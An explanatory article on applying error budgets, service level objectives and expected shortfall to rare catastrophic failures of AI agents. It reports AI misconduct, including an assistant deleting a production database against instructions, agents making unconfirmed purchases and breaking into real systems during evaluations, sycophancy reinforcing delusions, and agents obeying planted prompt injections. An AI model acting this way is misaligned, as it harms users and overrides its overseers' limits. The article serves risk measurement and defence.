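# Release thresholds and error budgets for rare catastrophic failures in deployed AI systems

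## What does it mean to limit a rare failure?

Companies that build artificial intelligence systems test them before release and again before any substantial update. Most of these tests measure how well the system does its job. Fewer address how often it will do something seriously harmful, such as leaking a customer's data, exceeding its permissions or destroying records. A developer can set a maximum rate for such failures in advance and hold the system back until the evidence shows that it stays within that limit. Other industries already do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this target as one of the precedents for AI.

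Limiting rare failures matters most for agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Bad advice from a chatbot usually does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent that runs the wrong deletion command does harm immediately.

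A *safety event* is a single serious failure in use, such as one data leak, one action beyond the agent's permissions, or one irreversible deletion. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities to fail, counted in a stated unit such as messages, tasks or tool calls. The *failure rate* is the number of safety events divided by exposure. A *release threshold* is a limit that the developer sets in advance and must show the system meets before releasing or updating it.

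Suppose an AI agent does clerical work for many companies. It handles 10 million tasks a month and makes about 20 tool calls per task, or about 200 million calls in total. If one task in a million ends in a safety event, the agent's owner should expect about ten events a month, even though 99.9999% of tasks finish without one.

### Which failures count

The harms range from one customer's leaked records to damage on the scale of a society. Both ends can reasonably be called catastrophic, the lower one because the leaked records cannot be made secret again. Rabanser and colleagues give two examples from the lower part of the range: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, places large-scale cyberattacks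 on critical infrastructure at the upper end. Its mildest case, a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot made up in 2022, is an ordinary business error that the airline could fix with money.

Even a clear breach of permissions may do little harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of cases with minimal real-world impact, including one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Developers therefore sort failures by harm into *severity tiers* and can give each tier its own limit.

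A single score that combines frequency and severity can give the same rating to two agents that few customers would regard as equally safe. Separate limits for each severity tier avoid this problem. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a combined safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and subtracting the product from 1. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because, they argue, violations are a "tail phenomenon" and an average would obscure an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The same objection seems to apply to the safety score, since an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks.

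Separate limits also guard against being misled by a falling failure rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest possible loss per incident appears to be rising. If that is right, a developer could truthfully report a lower failure rate every year while the expected harm grew. A reliability tracker at Princeton shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The newest models violate constraints less often, but infrequent, severe failures can still block deployment.

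### The unit changes the rate

The invented agent's ten monthly events amount to one per million tasks, one per 20 million tool calls, or, if users send four messages per task, one per 4 million messages. A threshold of "one in a million" therefore means little until the developer names the unit. It would allow this agent ten events a month if counted per task, and 200 if counted per tool call.

A failure rate per tool call can also fall without making customers any safer. Agents differ greatly in how many steps they take, and a single run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out. Suppose an update makes the invented agent use 40 tool calls per task instead of 20, and the ten monthly events continue. The failure rate per tool call halves, but customers are no safer. A rate per task avoids this problem,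 but it counts a two-minute task and a day-long task equally.

The rate per user can be several times the rate per message, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in the conversations of 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages, a ratio of seven. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, a ratio of five. These figures measure how often such conversations arise and do not directly measure how often the model responds badly.

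Sometimes the developer has little choice of unit. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests that reach its public API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) into whole sessions, so its study of agents there counted individual tool calls. A sample of tool calls over-represents long tasks, because they contribute more calls. The study also makes it possible to estimate failures per irreversible action. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls classified by Anthropic's own model, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. With the same mix, the invented agent would take 1.6 million irreversible actions a month. If all ten of its safety events came from those actions, its failure rate would be one in 160,000 irreversible actions, compared with one in 20 million tool calls.

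Defining exposure as opportunities to fail matters because the failure rate depends on what is counted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins to real organisations' systems across six runs, a rate of one in 47,000 by incident or one in 23,500 by run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth break-in, and a deliberately broad search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million gives one in 120 million, but that denominator includes transcripts in which the model had no internet access and so no opportunity to break in. Only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to merit a closer look.

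### The chance of at least one event

Write p for the failure rate and n for the exposure, both in the same unit. The expected number of events is np. For severe harms a developer may care more about the chance that any event happens at all. A single opportunity passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the opportunities are independent, all n pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore

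P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. It follows that (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718, and

P(at least one event) ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations and noted that a behaviour with a true rate of roughly 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The expected number of instances is np = 100,000 × 0.00003 = 3, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95. The other 5% of the time, a sample of that size would contain no instances even though the behaviour exists.

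For the invented agent, with n = 10 million tasks a month, the approximation gives:

| Failure rate per task | Expected events a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | over 99.999% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 11% |

An agent that fails once in 100 million tasks is more likely than not to fail at least once in its first year. Whether that is tolerable depends on the failure's severity tier. A leaked address may be tolerable, but an attack on a power grid is not.

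The same arithmetic explains why tests can miss failures that are bound to occur in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts has np = 0.01, so it has about a 1% chance of containing such a prompt. A deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred. This gap in scale is realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

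Using a single p for every task is a simplification, since some requests are far more dangerous than others. Jones and colleagues give each query its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply sampled from the model for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which they call the aggregate risk. When every probability is small, this is close to 1 − e^(−s), where s is their sum. The sum is ten for ten million tasks with a one-in-a-million risk each, and also for ten million tasks of which 1,000 carry a 1% risk and the rest none. Testing randomly chosen tasks would find failures equally slowly in both cases, but in the second, a tester who knew which 1,000 tasks to try would find one quickly.

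The assumption that failures are independent is the less reliable one. A faulty tool or confusing document can make many tasks fail at once, and of the six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents, four broke into the same organisation. Suppose the invented agent's events came in batches of ten, with one batch a month on average. Its failure rate would still be one per million tasks, but the chance of at least one event in a month would fall from 99.995% to 63%, and bad months would have 20 or 30 events.

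### Before release and after

A developer applies a release threshold before deployment, when the failure rate can only be inferred from tests and forecasts. After release, the developer can count actual failures relative to exposure. Production engineers' standard tool for this is the error budget, the number of failures that a service's target permits over a set period.

OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in its model GPT-5.4 Thinking before release, then measured the same rates on real traffic. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and the invented agent's failures are 20 times rarer than that, at one in 4 million messages.

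Failure counts after release are also noisy. An agent that averages 10 independent failures a month will have between 5 and 15 in about 92% of months, so a month with 14 is poor evidence that it has breached a limit of 10. More months of data would settle the question, but a company can wait for them only if it can tolerate more failures. When even one failure can be catastrophic, the first one observed is already the outcome the limit was meant to prevent. Jones and colleagues single out these high-stakes risks as the ones for which testing beforehand matters most.

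### Ordinary use and attack

The discussion so far has treated failures as accidents. Rabanser and colleagues also limit their reliability measures to natural variation and incidental faults, excluding deliberate attacks. An attacker can change the failure rate. One common attack on agents is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will read them as commands. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared runs with and without such instructions, averaging over 16 models. Agents followed the planted instructions in 11.1% of the runs that contained them. The rate in the ordinary runs was necessarily 0.0%, because those runs contained no planted instructions.

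To convert the 11.1% into a failure rate in use, a developer needs to know how often attacks occur. If one in 100,000 of the hypothetical agent's tasks contained a planted instruction, the agent would encounter 100 a month and follow about 11. If each of those caused a safety event, attacks would raise the monthly total from ten to about 21. But the share of tasks under attack depends on the attackers rather than the agent, and it can rise a hundredfold in a week if somebody discovers that the attack is profitable.

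Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has an 11.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.889^10, or 69%. A persistent attacker will probably do better, since they can learn from each failure.

Test results on hard cases need similar care. OpenAI's model complied with the company's guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, but OpenAI had selected those conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 8% is useful for comparing successive models. Neither that figure nor an attack success rate can be used as p in the formula above unless n is the number of hard cases or attempted attacks, respectively.

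## How do error budgets decide when software may be released?

Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Much of the discipline took shape at Google, where the budget was meant to settle a recurring dispute between two teams. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that product developers want to release often because companies tend to judge them on how fast they ship new features, while reliability engineers want to hold releases back because they are judged on how rarely the service breaks. Without an agreed measure, the result may depend on who negotiates better. An error budget is a number both teams accept in advance, and developers may release until it runs out.

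### From an indicator to a budget

The team first chooses an indicator of how well the service works. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends a ratio of good events to all events, such as successful requests divided by total requests. The team must also decide where to measure. A server's log misses requests that never reached the server. Code running in the user's browser can record those, but it takes more work to build.

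Next, the team sets a *service level objective* (SLO), the share of good events it aims for over a time window, such as 99.9% of requests in four weeks. The error budget follows from that share and the exposure:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × exposure.

A service with a 99.9% service level objective (SLO) that receives 3 million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 3,000 failed requests. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of that budget.

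Google's *Service Level Objectives* warns against basing an SLO on current performance, because the team may commit itself to a level that only heroic effort can sustain, but *Implementing SLOs* accepts current performance as a starting point when the team has nothing better. In its worked example, a mobile game's servers received 3,663,253 requests in four weeks and answered 97.123% of them successfully. Rounding down gives an SLO of 97% and a budget of 109,897 failures. This target is easy to meet at first, but that doesn't show that players will tolerate 3% of requests failing. Google therefore wants agreement on the target from product managers, who judge whether it is good enough for users; developers, who accept what will happen if the service misses it; and the engineers who have to defend it.

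Google favours a rolling four-week window, which always contains the same number of weekends, when traffic may differ. Calendar months vary in their number of weekends, and *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) points out a worse problem with them. A team that exceeds its error budget on the first of the month cannot release for the rest of it, while a team that does so on the 28th may face no delay, because its next release falls in a new month with a new budget.

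The budget also helps a team decide what to fix. In the game example, one faulty release causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the four-week budget, and one database failure causes about 72,000, or 65%. If two or three releases go wrong every year and the database fails once in five years, faulty releases use at least twice as much budget as database failures in the long run, even though each one causes fewer errors.

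### Why the target is below 100%

Reliability engineers don't aim for 100% reliability, partly because they cannot reach it. Even with spare components and automatic recovery, several parts will sometimes fail together. Users would not experience perfect reliability anyway, since they reach the service through phones and networks that also fail. Google measured typical background error rates between 0.01% and 1% for internet providers. Users would find it hard to tell a service that fails much less often than that from a perfect one.

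Each improvement also costs much more than the last, sometimes 100 times as much. Google gives the example of a service with revenue of $1 million in which every request has equal value. Raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99% would recover 0.09% of that revenue, or $900, so the improvement is a poor investment if it costs more than that.

Change is the largest source of outages, so a team that had to keep a service perfect could never safely add a feature or apply a security patch. Because no failure would be allowed, the team would also spend its time reacting to each one.

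Google treats the reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because exceeding it takes effort that could have gone into features. Other teams may also wrongly come to depend on the extra reliability. Google's internal service Chubby was so consistently available that its operators introduced planned outages.

Most of this reasoning assumes that a failed request does little harm and that the user can try again. The $900 calculation measures a failure by the revenue lost, which is reasonable for a page that does not load but not for a leaked medical record.

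### What happens when the budget runs out

An error budget affects releases only if the company has agreed what to do when the budget is used up. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, describes such an agreement for a game service at Google that releases new server code every day. With a service level objective (SLO) of 99.9%, a service that receives 1 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for top-priority bugs and security problems, until the service is back within its SLO.

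The policy is justified mainly because changes account for roughly 70% of outages. Stopping changes removes the most common cause of new errors and frees developers to work on reliability. Thurgood adds that the policy is not meant as a punishment.

What the developers do during the freeze depends on what used up the error budget. If it was their own bug or procedural mistake, they must work on reliability. They may continue building features if it was a company-wide network problem, or if the errors affected only users outside the SLO's scope, such as security testers.

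Even when the budget is not exhausted, the team must write a postmortem if a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, here more than 200 errors. The postmortem analyzes what went wrong and must include at least one top-priority action to address the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must include work on it in the next quarter's plan. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or the required action.

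The rule can be hard to apply. With a rolling 30-day window, an outage that uses the whole month's budget in a day would stop releases for a month. Hilton and colleagues concede that this may be unacceptable and suggest releasing much less often instead. A company could also raise the share of developers' time spent on reliability from, say, 5% to 50% until the service recovers.

Freezes can cause failures. If developers keep writing features while they cannot release them, the changes pile up and reach users all at once. Hilton and colleagues report that Google expects an unusually bad week after the freezes it imposes around events such as Black Friday. They also describe a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to release a critical feature during a freeze. Each use should count as a failure and lead to a postmortem, to discourage frequent use.

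The software company GitLab applies a milder version. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95%, which allows about 20 minutes of unavailability in 28 days. A team that exceeds this allowance must commit to reliability work and treat features as secondary, but GitLab considers further restrictions only after the team exceeds its budget for three consecutive months. GitLab also grants exceptions, and temporarily lowered one team's target to 99.79%, or about 85 minutes, so that the team could concentrate on a long-term redesign. Netflix is replacing another kind of freeze, the blanket halt that companies impose during high-risk periods, with rules based on each service's risk, according to its engineers' talk in USENIX's *SREcon26 Americas Conference Program* (2026).

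These compromises make the budget less automatic than it first appears. Google notes that the method depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch. Not every company has adopted the method, either. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports that 46% of surveyed companies used SLOs, and 40% of those had done so for a year or less.

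### How fast the budget is going

A team that waits for the budget to run out will act too late. Engineers therefore watch the burn rate, the speed at which a service uses its budget relative to the speed that would use exactly all of it by the end of the window:

burn rate = observed failure rate ÷ (1 − SLO).

With an SLO of 99.9% over 30 days, a failure rate of 1% gives a burn rate of 10, and the budget lasts three days. A total outage gives a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

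Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests calling an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in one hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so this is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4, or a failure rate of 1.44% if the budget allows 0.1% of requests to fail. Slower overspending, such as using 10% of the budget in three days, can wait until the next working day. Google also recommends checking that the burn rate is still high over the last five minutes, so that the alarm stops soon after the problem ends.

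Burn rates are unhelpful when a service receives few requests. If it receives ten an hour and one fails, the failure rate for that hour is 10%, or 100 times the permitted 0.1%. (Google's text gives 1,000 times, apparently a slip.) That failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, although it may have no cause worth investigating. Google's suggestions include generating artificial requests, monitoring several related services together, and lowering the SLO.

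Very strict targets create a different problem. With a 99.999% target, a total outage uses up the monthly budget in 26 seconds, probably before any alarm reaches an engineer. The team therefore has to make total outages very unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. A change that failed completely for those users would then take 43 minutes to use up the budget. A limit on safety events is likely to have both problems, since the events are few and the limit is strict.

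### Percentile targets

Some failures are a matter of degree. A reply that takes ten seconds may be correct but useless to someone who has given up waiting. Average response time is a poor measure of such failures. Google gives the example of a service that answered a typical request in about 50 milliseconds but took 20 times as long for 5% of requests. Response times for the slowest requests changed significantly during the day, but an alarm based on the average would have missed the change.

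A *percentile target* is a limit that a given share of cases must meet. The 99th percentile of response time is the time within which 99% of replies arrive. For the mobile game, Google proposes that 90% of requests be answered in under 450 milliseconds and 99% in under 900. Each target is an SLO in which a good event is a fast enough reply, so each has its own budget. Of the 3,663,253 requests, 366,325 may miss the first limit and 36,632 may miss the second.

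A percentile target limits the number of bad cases but not their severity. With the first target alone, a tenth of replies could take a minute each. The second target covers most of those replies but sets no limit for the slowest 1%, so all 36,632 of those requests could take an hour each and the service would still pass.

Percentiles are also hard to combine. Hartmann (2019), in *Latency SLOs Done Right*, warns that engineers cannot aggregate percentiles from different machines or periods, which an SLO covering several weeks requires. Averaging the 99th percentiles of two servers, for example, gives a server with 1% of the traffic as much weight as one with 99%. Engineers can avoid this problem by counting the slow requests on each server and adding the counts.

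### Language models and agents

Speed and availability targets apply to language models with little change. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025) describes SLOs for the AI platform at Bloomberg, the financial data company. One example requires the first token (piece of text) of a reply to arrive within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of traffic over a rolling day. Another requires the server to handle more than 99.9% of requests without returning a server-error code. Software can check both targets without judging the quality of the answer.

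Quality is harder to count. Munaf (2026), a reliability engineer at TikTok, points out in the talk *Observability for LLMs* that a request can return the web's standard success code when the answer is wrong or unsafe. In one example incident, complaints rose although the error rate stayed normal and replies became only slightly slower. The servers were short of memory, so fewer reference documents fitted into each request and more answers were cut off. An error budget based on server errors would not have detected the problem.

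Munaf would have engineers respond quickly to slow first tokens or a falling success rate for tool calls, and watch a second group of signals, including quality scores, for gradual decline. This seems sensible while quality scores remain less dependable than timings, but it also makes a drop in quality less likely to stop a release.

Brendan Burns of Microsoft, whose talk appears in USENIX's *SREcon25 Americas Conference Program* (2025), says a new model or prompt is rarely simply working or broken. It may improve some replies and worsen others, so developers have to compare results across many users' requests before deciding whether to withdraw it.

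For agents, the natural indicator is the share of tasks completed successfully. *agent sre*, an open-source package on PyPI for monitoring agents, gives an example with a target of 95% over 24 hours and an error budget of 5%. In the example code, the developer's software reports to the package whether each task succeeded, so someone or something must judge success before the budget can be calculated.

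Another language model can grade the results, a method Griffith and Furino include for monitoring agents. The grader's mistakes then become part of the measured failure rate. If it wrongly rejects 1% of good results, those mistakes alone are ten times the budget of a 99.9% SLO. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, proposes keeping two budgets. One uses a quick, approximate measure to raise alarms in real time. The other uses carefully graded samples to give the organisation a weekly figure to review. This slower figure can show when the quick measure has become misleading.

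Quality targets also tend to be looser than availability targets. tianpan.co's *SLOs for Non-Deterministic Systems* (2026) suggests separate error budgets of 10% for relevance, 5% for factual accuracy, 1% for correctly formatted output and 0.1% for safety violations. It advises teams to measure current performance first, since a 95% target is of little use for a system that answers 82% of questions correctly. This is close to the practice Google warns about, but a team that cannot yet meet any demanding target may have little alternative.

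### A 99.9% objective for the example agent

The invented agent performs 10 million tasks a month, so an SLO of 99.9% permits 10,000 failed tasks. Under Thurgood's policy, an incident that caused more than 2,000 tasks to fail would require a postmortem. Google's suggested alarm would call an engineer if about 200 tasks failed within an hour. If total failures passed 10,000, the developer would stop updating the agent, except for urgent and security fixes, until it met its SLO again.

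The developer would need to set the objective per task. The agent makes about 20 tool calls per task. If one failed call is enough to spoil a task and 99.9% of calls succeed, only about 98% of tasks (0.999^20) will succeed, leaving roughly 198,000 failures a month. To keep failures to 10,000 a month, about 99.995% of calls would have to succeed.

The agent's ten monthly safety events would use 0.1% of this budget if each counted as one failed task, as a misfiled invoice does. If an update raised them to 1,000 a month, they would use 10%, which is too little to require a postmortem or to stop the next release by itself.

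## Why is a data leak different from a slow response?

An error budget gives every failure the same weight. This is about right for slow responses. Someone who waits a minute for a reply loses a minute or gives up, so 10,000 slow replies do roughly 10,000 times as much harm as one. But a data leak can expose one address or every record a company holds, and the budget would count either one as a single failed task.

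### Size and permanence

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, so an accuracy target would not distinguish them. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

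Unlike a slow request, which a user can retry, a data leak can't be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible actions, and argues that they increase the need for controls that can stop an agent mid-task. Some actions are reversible only under certain conditions, such as a bank transfer that the bank will cancel if it hasn't settled.

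Irreversible harm also fits badly with a rolling window. An error budget measured over four weeks recovers as older failures drop out of the window. That is reasonable for an outage, since the service is working again, but a leak from five weeks ago also stops counting, even though the records are still public.

### What lies beyond a percentile

Suppose two versions of the invented agent both finish 99.8% of their 10 million monthly tasks without loss. In version A, each remaining task costs $100 to fix. Version B is the same except that one task in a million leaks a customer's records, and each leak costs $1 million.

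| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no loss | 9,980,000 | 9,980,000 |
| Tasks costing $100 | 20,000 | 19,990 |
| Tasks costing $1 million | 0 | 10 |
| 99.9th percentile of loss | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss a month | $2 million | $12 million |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of tasks | $100 | $1,100 |

The 99.9th percentile is the same for both, and it would still be $100 if each leak cost $1 billion.

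Banks had this problem with value at risk, a percentile of the losses on their investments. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, point out that value at risk gives the smallest loss in a chosen share of worst cases, when the natural thing to ask for is the average. That average is the *expected shortfall*. To calculate it for the worst share α of n cases, sort the losses and average the largest αn of them:

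expected shortfall = (sum of the αn largest losses) ÷ αn.

For version B, the worst 0.1% is 10,000 tasks. Ten of these are leaks that cost $10 million in total, and the other 9,990 tasks cost $999,000, so the average is about $1,100. The average has to cover exactly 10,000 tasks. Averaging every loss at or above the 99.9th percentile would include all 20,000 tasks that cost at least $100 and lower the result to about $600. *SHARP* (2026), a method for comparing the social harms of language models, uses this second kind of average for the worst 5% of prompts. The two averages agree as long as few prompts tie at the cut-off.

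A developer can also lower a percentile measure of risk by splitting a product in two. If two independent products each have a 0.07% chance of a $1 million leak in any month, the 99.9th percentile of monthly loss is zero for each. Combined into one product, they have a 0.14% chance of at least one leak, so the percentile is $1 million. The expected shortfall for the worst 0.1% of months is $700,000 for each product and about $1 million for the two together. Acerbi and Tasche show that the expected shortfall of a combination never exceeds the sum of its parts, so splitting a product cannot reduce the total.

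After heavy trading losses in the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its 2016 rules. *The market risk framework* (Basel Committee, 2019) explains that value at risk had not captured extreme losses well enough.

Expected shortfall is hard to estimate, as *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* warns. A developer who ran version B on 10,000 test tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing a leak. Without one, version B's estimated shortfall would be no higher than version A's. The developer also has to put a price on each harm, which is manageable for a wrong refund but much harder for a death. Expected shortfall is a good way to compare known losses, but it cannot reveal a loss that is absent from the data.

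### Failures that arrive together

In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found it sycophantic, for example in reinforcing users' delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites this as a case of one company's decision affecting many users at once. Human employees make mistakes too, but the paper notes that no employer can change how all of them think at once. Three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so a single provider's update can affect many deployments.

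Suppose an update to the invented agent caused leaks in one task in 10,000, and the developer withdrew it after a day. The agent would have handled about 333,000 tasks and caused 33 leaks, more than three months' worth at its usual rate of ten a month. A faulty update can also slow down every response, but withdrawing the update ends most of that harm.

Using models from several companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than independent programs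 would. A majority vote among five of these programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

Better models may make this worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets and found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. When the models faced adversarial information, their participation produced errors five to seven times as large as noise alone did. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds outside these simulated markets.

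Correlated errors matter for any developer who uses one model to check another. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task in 1,000, and a checker independently misses one mistake in 1,000, then a dangerous mistake gets through in one task in a million. If the checker tends to make the same errors as the agent and misses half of the agent's mistakes, one gets through in every 2,000 tasks.

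*Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions two things that reduce the danger. Providers run several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it doesn't stop a leak that nobody has noticed.

### Attackers and unnoticed events

Classical reliability engineering assumes that engineers can define a failure, roughly predict the demands on a system, and specify its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of this yet holds for AI agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. An agent has no fixed failure rate to measure unless its mix of tasks is settled.

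Attackers make this problem much worse because they look for the worst input. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how an autonomous agent found a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the platform's database. A flaw that ordinary users never trigger adds nothing to the failure rate until somebody finds it, and after that it may work every time. The rate drops again when the developer repairs the flaw, so an average over the whole period would not describe the rate before the discovery, between the discovery and the repair, or after the repair.

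Developers may not know how many failures have occurred. A server can time every reply, but an agent that has done something wrong may keep producing plausible output. Suppose the developer of the invented agent notices one in five safety events, and so counts two of the ten that occur each month. If better monitoring then catches four in five, the count rises to eight, although the agent has not changed. Judging the developer by that count would discourage better monitoring. Partnership on AI also warns that a poorly calibrated monitoring system can overwhelm the people watching it or miss critical failures.

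### Scoring safety separately

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA contains 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web or working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after excluding 24 that contained errors.

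*Consistency* is how alike repeated runs of a task are. The researchers ran each task five times and scored the outcomes as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0.04 if the agent completes it in three runs out of five. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and outcomes were inconsistent for every model. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency.

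*Robustness* is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored well when the researchers injected faults into tool calls or changed the format of data. Their scores varied much more when the researchers reworded the instructions, which is worrying because customers will phrase the same request in many ways.

*Predictability* is how well an agent's confidence matches its chance of success. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The main score was 1 minus the average squared difference between that rating and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Anthropic's recent Claude models gave relatively accurate ratings. On the airline tasks, however, all the agents were overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were even modestly able to identify which of their answers were wrong. A developer could not rely on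 most of these agents to refer their mistakes to a person.

For *safety*, a language model checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking the customer had not asked to change or opening an account without checking the caller's identity. The most capable model from each provider broke the fewest rules. Severe violations were rare, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

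Over the 24 months these releases span, accuracy rose steadily, but the average of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only a little. Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint, so an update that made an agent more consistent but less safe would fail.

This rule seems right, but tests of this size can enforce it only for fairly common violations. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent committed a severe violation in one run in 1,000, those runs would have about a 12% chance of including one.

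### Fewer incidents, larger losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to calculate an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index combines media reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the volume of text that models processed, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 variations that left out one or two of the data sources.

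A fall is plausible, but its size is doubtful. The incident index has only three annual values, and it mixes actual harm with harm that the companies prevented, for example by banning an account. If journalists lose interest in routine AI failures, the ratio will fall even if the technology is no safer. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall of about 12%, because OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold. That figure may understate the fall, since a company that invests in detection finds more violations.

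The paper's evidence that the largest losses are growing comes mainly from individual cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. According to the paper, some of the wrongful-death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

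A few prominent lawsuits cannot show how losses are distributed. Nineteen times as much use would probably produce a larger worst loss even if each use were as dangerous as before. The paper's lead author also works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in the subject. Still, agents now handle more consequential work, which is an independent reason to expect larger losses.

If incidents per use fell by 80% while the average loss per incident rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double. Insurers also face the risk that one loss may exceed everything else in their portfolio. To protect themselves, they currently exclude some risks and cap payouts at tens of millions of dollars. A developer cannot similarly cap the harm a leak does to the people whose records are exposed.

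### Is any number of leaks acceptable?

Google wants its teams to use their error budgets to release faster. Applying that idea to leaked medical records is repellent, and it is also bad management. A team that has used six of its ten permitted leaks has little reason to investigate the sixth, and over time the allowance may come to seem normal. When money cannot repair the harm, the people affected could reasonably say that nobody was entitled to set an allowance on their behalf, which is another reason to favour zero tolerance.

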